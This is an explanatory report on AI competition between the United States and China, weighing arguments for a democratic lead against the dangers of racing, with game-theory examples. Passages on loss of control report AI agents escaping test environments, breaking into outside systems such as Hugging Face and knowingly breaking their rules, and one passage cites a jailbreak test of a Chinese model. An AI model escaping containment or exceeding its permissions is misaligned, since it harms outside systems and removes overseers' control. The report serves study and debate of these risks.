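# AI competition between states and the security and power of democracies

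## How AI bears on the security and relative power of democracies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do with their minds, such as writing, programming, translating, recognising objects and planning. States compete over it because a system that writes a company's code can also help an army pick targets or an intelligence service break into a foreign network. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. The United States is a democracy, a state that chooses its government in free, competitive elections, while China is an autocracy, a state without such elections. Many people therefore see their rivalry as a contest between two kinds of government, and ask how it will affect democracies in general.

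A democracy's security and its relative power are different things, though people often conflate them. Security depends on whether another state can attack it or coerce it by threatening to. Relative power is how its economic, military and political means compare with those of autocracies. A small democracy with a strong ally may be very safe while having almost no power of its own. The United States in 2021 was closer to the reverse. It had the world's strongest armed forces, but Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who led a national commission on AI, warned in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. A blockade of that plant would have seriously harmed the country, however much it spent on its forces.

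An American lead in AI counts toward the combined power of democracies, but countries such as Canada and Japan gain from it only to the extent that the United States shares the technology or uses it to defend them.

### Five routes from AI to security and power

AI affects the security of democracies most directly through cyber operations, in which one state breaks into another's computers to spy, steal or sabotage. Finding a flaw in the software that runs a power grid can take a skilled team months. A capable AI model can search many programs for such flaws at once, though the grid's defenders can use the same model to find and repair them first.

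Influence operations are covert or deceptive campaigns by a state or its agents to sway opinion in another country. With a language model, one officer can run hundreds of fake accounts that argue in fluent local slang before an election. Schmidt and Work wrote in 2021 that hostile states were already using AI-enabled disinformation to divide democracies.

AI in weapons can do part of a pilot's or an analyst's job. A drone that recognises its target by itself can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link to its operator. Schmidt and Work expected states, criminals and terrorists to build such weapons from drones that anyone can buy. Militaries have also used large general-purpose models in war. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran.

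Economic growth changes relative power more slowly. If two economies start out equal and AI raises annual growth in one of them from 2 to 3 percent, after twenty years that economy will be about a fifth larger than the other, and its government will be able to spend more on ships, research and aid to allies.

The last route is control of supplies. A state that makes or can block something its rivals need for AI, above all advanced chips, can slow them down or extract concessions. This route also includes physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of how AI becomes an instrument of national power, cites Iran's use of drones against data centres as a direct way to cut an adversary's AI capacity.

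Cyber and influence operations mostly threaten security, and a state far weaker than its target can carry them out. Economic growth mostly changes relative power, over decades, while weapons and supplies affect both security and relative power.

### Compute, frontier models and the idea of a decisive lead

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute. Compute matters to governments because the chips come from a small number of factories and customs officers can stop them at a border. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

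Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and compute, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

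The forecast matters here because a small lead might grow into a large one. If advanced models can do AI research, the country that has them first can use them to build better ones, and the gap between leader and follower may widen. The leader could eventually gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race, this idea became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, along with the ideas that AGI was close and that it would arrive suddenly.

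The argument for a decisive advantage assumes that AGI will arrive soon, that it will arrive suddenly, and that rivals will be slow to copy it. If AGI is decades away, today's leader may not be the leader by then. If it comes gradually, or if rivals can copy each advance within months, the leader may never be able to dictate terms.

Even pursuing such a lead can set off what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. A government may build military data centres purely to defend its networks, but its rival cannot see their purpose and has to plan for the possibility that they are meant for attack. Both sides can end up spending more and feeling less safe than when they began, even though neither wanted a conflict.

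Clancy and Naugle diagrammed this kind of loop for AI. In it, a threat from an adversary pushes a government to put more chips, electricity, water and skilled workers into AI. The adversary faces the same choices, and each side also gains a reason to damage the other's supplies. Their model is qualitative, and they present its dynamics as hypotheses. It explains how an AI arms race could feed itself but doesn't establish whether one is under way.

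### From China's 2017 plan to the Shenzhen summit

China's cabinet, the State Council, completed a national AI plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan, translated by DigiChina as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and a new engine of economic development. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council also acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips.

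The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Schmidt and Work, delivered its final report to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). Its fifteen members came from technology companies, universities and the security services. The commission said America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It judged China an AI peer in many areas and ahead in some applications. It also described the contest as one of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, and wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

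Those came on 7 October 2022, and they struck at the weakness the State Council had conceded five years before. Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials announced that sellers would need a licence to send China certain advanced chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for factories making chips beyond a set level of sophistication. For factories under Chinese ownership the bureau would presume a refusal. The reasons it gave were largely military: China was using these capabilities to develop weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems. It named human rights abuses too. (Transformer includes model weights, the trained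 parameters of an AI system, among the items under control from that date. The bureau's announcement does not list them.)

Donald Trump's second administration kept the language of a race but changed part of the strategy. It published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, according to the copy archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The opening sentence puts America "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Under the third, officials proposed to enforce the chip controls more strictly and to sell American AI to allies and partners as widely as possible. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, which is quite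 a different goal from reaching AGI first.

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI safety while still in dispute over chips. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders differed on how to govern AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over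 AI chips and export controls remained open. A day later, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the truce.

### Which states count as democracies

Any claim about the power of democracies depends on which states count as democracies. V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, is a widely used source that asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions. From those scores, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, compared with 88 and 91 in the previous year's edition. A change of one country means little, because 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The imbalance is much larger by population, with 74 percent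 of people living in autocracies.

The United States' rating changed more than any other country's. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62), which ranked the country 51st of 179. This was the country's largest one-year fall since 1789. Nord and colleagues therefore reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, where elections are still free and competitive but the other protections are weaker. V-Dem's experts score elections only in years when a country holds them, so the election component of the 2025 score is based on the 2024 vote.

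The United States still counts as a democracy on V-Dem's index, though by a smaller margin than before, so American AI still counts towards the power of democracies. The classification also complicates efforts to build a democratic coalition. For example, V-Dem classifies India, which Segal lists among the middle powers in AI, as an electoral autocracy.

Nord and colleagues also calculate an average democracy score that weights each country by the size of its economy. It peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36 percent. The average can fall because autocracies gain a bigger share of world output, as China has, or because a rich democracy becomes less democratic while staying just as rich. It therefore doesn't directly measure the power of democracies. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop from 2024 to 2025 to political change in the United States, whose democracy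 score fell with no loss of economic weight.

### Five views of the competition

People who accept these facts still disagree about what the competition means for democracies. Some hold that democracies must stay ahead in AI because an autocracy with the best systems could coerce or overpower them. Others think the race itself is the danger, since governments and companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and frighten their rivals into doing the same. A third group argues that a lead in frontier models matters less than either side thinks, because power comes mainly from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and a state. Domestic critics worry that leaders will use the rivalry to excuse weaker rules for AI companies, more surveillance and fewer checks on their own power. For the many democracies that build no frontier models, the pressing problem may be that they depend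 on chips and models that a foreign government or company can withhold.

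## The case that democracies must stay ahead

People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI worry about what an autocracy would do with the best systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a stark account of the danger in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness. He wrote that a dictator with superintelligence could police his population with machines that never disobey, and so avoid the coups and revolts that ended earlier dictatorships. The dictator could then impose his will on other countries. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. He did not base his argument on the superiority of American values, and wrote that he did not know which values were right.

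Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a diplomatic response to the same worry later that year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting military superiority as pressure and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, so that more and more countries would want to join. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, similarly argued that governments must help "democratic AI" stay ahead of authoritarian AI, according to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*.

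Amodei (2025) told the incoming Trump administration in January that it could win a "historic advantage" for America and the free world. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan made American dominance official policy. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that praises the plan, expects the outcome of the contest to depend on who innovates and gains users abroad fastest.

The fullest recent version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the company published on 14 May. All these versions rely, with different emphasis, on four premises:

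1. Frontier AI shifts the military balance, so a state that falls far behind may be unable to defend itself.
2. The states that lead in AI set the rules for how everyone uses it.
3. A lead buys time for safety work and gives leverage over rivals.
4. The United States and its allies can have such a lead if they tighten policy now.

### Anthropic's four fronts and two scenarios

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about which countries make the best use of AI in their companies and public services. Global distribution is about whose chips and models the world economy runs on. Resilience is the ability to stay politically stable while AI upends the economy. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because better models help a country on the other fronts. But it concedes that China could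 make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad.

The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In the first, American officials have tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing, so a capability that an American laboratory releases in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Defenders use the time to repair their networks. More countries join the American side, which enlarges the market for American AI and gives the United States more to bargain with in talks with China.

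In the second version, officials have left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing adopts them across its economy and armed forces faster than the democracies adopt their own. Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with older chips and cheap models that are good enough for most buyers. Chinese hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and the democracies gain no security from having developed the technology first.

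American policy decides the outcome in both of the paper's scenarios for 2028. The paper includes no scenario in which Washington tightens every control and China catches up anyway, or in which the United States leads and uses its lead badly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding complains that Anthropic holds its beliefs like religious doctrine and won't consider evidence against them. That is harsh on a paper that presents its scenarios as illustrations, but the paper does leave out the cases that would test its argument.

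### How far a lead shifts the military balance

Aschenbrenner's main evidence in Situational Awareness is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the technological gap between them at 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the usual pace. At that pace, a rival only two or three years behind would face a technological gap as wide as Iraq's.

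The conclusion depends on the assumed speed. If AI only doubles the pace of military research, a two-year lead is worth four years of ordinary progress. That would be useful in a war, but far less decisive than the coalition's advantage in 1991. The coalition had also already deployed its better weapons in large numbers, whereas a country that leads in AI must still turn that lead into weapons. Aschenbrenner addressed this by assuming that robots would take over the factories as well.

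Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the premise, because a state that can destroy its enemy's cities is difficult to coerce, however capable its rival's AI is. Aschenbrenner thought a lead in AI would overcome them because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and automated factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, was less certain. He listed some similar methods, along with cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches, and acknowledged that they might not be feasible, but he thought the stakes too high to rely on nuclear deterrence holding. His argument can justify a good deal of spending on defence as insurance, but it doesn't show that any lead in AI would neutralise a nuclear arsenal.

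The best evidence for the premise comes from cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months matters because an attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone repairs it.

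But this supports staying ahead only in some capabilities. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a difference in capability matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, a democracy needs to find the flaws in its own power grid before an enemy does, but it may not need to be ahead at everything else.

### Who sets the rules

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the norms for its use. This is partly plausible, because developers decide what their models will refuse to do. The company cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had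 published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

So it matters whose models people use. It is less clear that the difference comes from the form of government, because a company that is behind and short of money might neglect safety in a democracy too. An American lead also would not take Chinese models off the market, because many are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them.

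The premise is weakest on repression inside autocracies. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies used facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications. None of that required a 2026 frontier model. A two-year American lead would delay better tools for the police there but leave them the ones they have. Amodei grants that even a balance of power could leave autocracies free to repress their own people with AI.

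The premise also assumes that the leader's rules will be democratic. Current Affairs objects that Amodei would give a terrible power to an American military under a president it regards as an imperialist, and the fall in America's democracy score makes this worry hard to dismiss. Amodei shares some of it. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party on his list of actors to worry about, and would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. In June 2026 he added that members of the democratic coalition should have to reject AI-powered repression. But it's hard to see how the other members would hold the United States to this, since they would depend on American technology and could hardly expel the country that supplies it.

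### Whether a lead buys safety

Safety work takes time, and a state with a rival close behind has little to spare. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagined that developers might have to stop for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself, to make sure they could still control it. Developers with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead afterward, but those with a two-month lead could end up four months behind, so they probably wouldn't stop. Amodei similarly describes a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may refuse to regulate at all for fear of losing.

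The main reply is that a leader may not use its lead to improve safety. A lead allows caution without giving anyone a reason for it. American laboratories also compete with one another. A company may be two years ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but only two weeks ahead of an American one, and its managers will worry more about the American rival.

Amodei's answer is to put all the companies in democratic countries under common legal rules. In the same essay, however, he says that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals because there is so much money to be made. The lead therefore won't produce the safety work without legislation, which the people making this argument have mostly failed to get.

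The belief that democracies must lead in AI can make people less willing to give up some of that lead for safety. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Others who want America to win rejected the idea, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Transformer notes that the investor Marc Andreessen had already used the danger of a Chinese victory as an argument against safety regulation.

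There is some evidence on the other side that a leading company can give up time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. But OpenAI stopped because of an accident, and there is no sign that it did so because it felt comfortably ahead of China.

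Supporters also reply that caution costs less than people think. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Under such laws, a country that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger. This argument is persuasive for rules about testing and disclosure, but it doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown.

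Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally good. The gain in speed is only roughly the square root of the gain in compute because researchers can't split every problem into parts and work on them all at once. By these estimates, the American laboratory could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. But Parrack warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy the finished models.

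### What the rival does in the meantime

A lead is also supposed to make rivals more willing to negotiate. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Anthropic also thinks that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

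The trouble comes before the deal, because a government that expects to lose permanently has its strongest reason to act just before the loss becomes final. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous", and that each side would be tempted to disable the other's data centres. He argued that a large lead makes for a calmer contest than a narrow one, since a rival that knows it can't win has to negotiate. That may be true once the lead is secure, but China would have a strong reason to stop it from becoming secure.

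The physicist Tegmark concludes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy goes against America's own security interests. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring that struggle about.

China's behaviour in 2026 gives some support to each side. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips, and Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Yet the same month, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while the chip controls were still in force, so pressure evidently didn't rule out a first agreement. But a channel for talks falls far short of the limits Aschenbrenner had in mind, and nothing shows that the American lead produced the agreement.

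### Whether tighter policy would produce the lead

Anthropic estimates that the United States currently leads by at least several months, and says Chinese laboratories have stayed this close in two ways. First, they obtain American chips by smuggling them or by renting data centres abroad, which is possible because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Second, they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of stronger models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to close the gaps in the chip controls, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad.

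It expects the effect to grow over time, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Speaking for Anthropic in the Senate, Tarun Chhabra (2025) made the same case and called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control.

Aschenbrenner wanted the same lead but disagreed about how to keep it. In 2024 he thought that the chips China could already make were good enough, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres, which favoured China because it builds power stations much faster. He also thought that America's real advantage was its algorithms, and that security at the laboratories was so poor that China could steal them. He would therefore have secured the laboratories first. If he was right, a single theft could end America's lead even if the chip controls worked as designed.

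Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" and does not show how it arrived at the figure, so the figure is best read as a target.

### Advocates with something to gain

Many of the people who urge this policy would profit from it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended Trump's second inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Anthropic sells the kind of model that a law against distillation would protect. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses the company of using a real danger to get rules that would entrench its position.

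Anthropic replies that its policies have cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with a Chinese majority owner, wherever they operate, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. These costs are real but seem bearable, since by Amodei's own account Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it was openly disagreeing with government policy.

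The argument could still be right, but these concerns are a reason to want outside evidence wherever it depends on a company's own judgement, as it does for how large a lead is achievable and how much harm distillation does.

### A defensive lead or lasting dominance

Many critics object to only part of the programme. Bauschard agrees that America can't stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough economic and military strength to deter an attack. But he rejects the pursuit of dominance, meaning a decisive lead that no rival could ever close. A defensive lead would instead let democracies counter each dangerous capability before a rival can use it against them.

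The case for a defensive lead rests on much weaker assumptions than the case for dominance. It requires only that falling far behind would be dangerous, which the evidence from cyber operations already suggests. Dominance requires AI to speed up military progress many times over, factories to keep pace with the research, nuclear deterrence to fail, and China to hold back meanwhile.

Anthropic states its objective as a "safe, near-term lead" and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But in its favourable scenario, the United States has an "overwhelming" advantage that reinforces itself and keeps growing. Amodei's version of a coalition of democracies would contain autocracies and limit how they use AI, as well as defend its members.

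Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is defensive depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If AI doubles the pace, the lead equals two to four years of ordinary progress, and China could live with that as it has with earlier American advantages. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, the same lead equals 10 to 20 years, which is close to the gap that led to the Iraqi army's destruction. Anthropic expects very fast progress. If Chinese leaders come to expect it too, they will have little reason to believe that an American lead of that size is only for defence.

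## The case that racing makes democracies less safe

A state that tries to win an AI race may lose it, frighten its rival into a war, or build a system that nobody can control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States would run all three risks in a race to superintelligence, and they urge it not to provoke China into racing.

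In this section, a state is racing when its main goal in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else, the definition used in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. A government that only wants enough AI to defend its networks isn't racing in this sense.

At most one state can win an AI race, and it may not be the United States. This alone is a weak argument against racing, since a state that stays out can lose too. The argument is stronger if an American sprint would draw China into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

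### How a race could lead to war

War brings losses to both sides, so two governments that agree on who would win can usually both do better by settling. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and both know that one side has a 70 percent chance of winning. The stronger side expects 60 from fighting and the weaker side 20, so both would do better with a 70-30 split. But if each side believes that it has the 70 percent chance, each expects 60, and no split of 100 can give them both that much.

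Rendall and colleagues think AI makes states more likely to disagree about their relative strength. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't count AI capability, and the tests for it are imprecise. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win.

A state that fears it will be weaker later may launch a preventive attack now, even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. In the same dispute, suppose China has an even chance of winning today but expects only a 10 percent chance once American AI has matured. Fighting now is worth 40 to China. If it waits, the United States will expect 80 from a war and won't settle for less, so China can hope for 20 at most. The United States could promise to be generous later, but it's hard to see what would make a state with overwhelming power keep its word.

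In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and have reason to stop it before completion. It might attack data centres and chip plants with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Or it might steal the results, in which case the United States would gain very little from racing. Better security at the laboratories would make theft harder, but would leave the rival with fewer alternatives to an attack.

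Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China hasn't grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides its project, which is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres.
- China thinks it can still win. That implies a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

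This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sudden and decisive advantage. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to strengthen states gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Why nuclear-armed rivals may hold back

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would come. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a rival's programme, and a missile strike would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. The cost of war was 10 in the example above, but if a state might lose several cities, the cost is greater than anything it could gain by fighting. Even a bad settlement later then looks better than war now.

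But nuclear weapons don't remove the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing its missiles to a surprise attack may also fire early, even if the fear is groundless.

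Scholars disagree about how well founded that fear would be. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Perry World House describes the underlying question as whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If the ambiguity is the main problem, there is some reason to get through that period quickly. But clarity can be dangerous too, because a state that knows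 it is losing has more reason to attack than one that is unsure.

A crisis over Taiwan seems a more likely route to war than a surprise strike on American data centres. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island, and China and the United States could already go to war over its status. In a simulation described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ruling is poor evidence of what Beijing would do, but it does show how a measure meant to slow a rival's AI could worsen an existing dispute.

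### How a race could end in loss of control

The third danger, losing control of an AI system, would threaten the winner as much as the loser. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues point to AI agents that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do far more harm, and people might not be able to switch it off.

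Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity's survival was large or that there was none.

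A race probably raises the risk, however large it is to begin with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety work also consists of tests that warn when a model is becoming dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer who can't stop without losing the race. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require extremely fast progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But very fast progress is the hardest kind to control, so the case for racing depends on the conditions in which winning would be most dangerous.

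People who favour speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants, so slowing development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously, but note that many of the necessary precautions are political. Parliaments need time to pass laws, and rival governments need time to negotiate. More advanced models can help with some of this work but can't do most of it.

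Racing also poses a danger particular to democracies. If a superintelligent system could overpower foreign armies, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project would threaten the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

### A worked example

Whether these dangers would deter a self-interested government depends on how large they are compared with the benefits of winning. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or show restraint. Mutual restraint is worth 60 to each. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If only one state races, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe; otherwise, that state wins. If both race, they take fewer precautions, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%; otherwise, each is equally likely to win.

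A lone racer has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, while the state that holds back has one of 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 100 = −5. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5.

| What one state can expect | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | 60 | −5 |
| It races | 90 | 5 |

Racing is the better choice whether the rival holds back (90 rather than 60) or races (5 rather than −5). So both states race and get 5, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

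The result changes if racing alone is more dangerous. When a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability p, it expects 100 − 200p, which falls below the 60 from mutual restraint once p passes 0.2. At p = 0.25 it expects only 50, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too. But against a rival that races, racing still gives 5 and restraint now gives −25. There are therefore two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

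The risk alone won't stop the race in such a game, because each state also has to trust the other to hold back. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 60q − 25(1 − q) and racing is worth 50q + 5(1 − q). Restraint is better only when q is above 0.75. A government that thought its rival 60 percent likely to hold back would race, even though it would much prefer that neither state raced.

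A government's decision to race also depends on how much it fears losing. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that thinks losing to China would be as bad as losing control of superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, so it goes ahead despite the risk to human survival. In this report's example, if losing were as bad as a catastrophe, a state would need to be 87.5 percent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 75 percent. Officials who describe defeat as the end of the free world make restraint harder to justify, whether or not they are right.

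### What other models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a similar model. The first state to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either state accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Two careful states have equal chances of winning, but a careful state has a probability x, below 0.5, of beating a rival that accelerates. A state that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x and gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is stable, provided that each state trusts the other to be careful.

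If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 30. Both states would then accelerate if the risk lowered each state's payoff by 20, but both could hold back if it lowered each payoff by 40.

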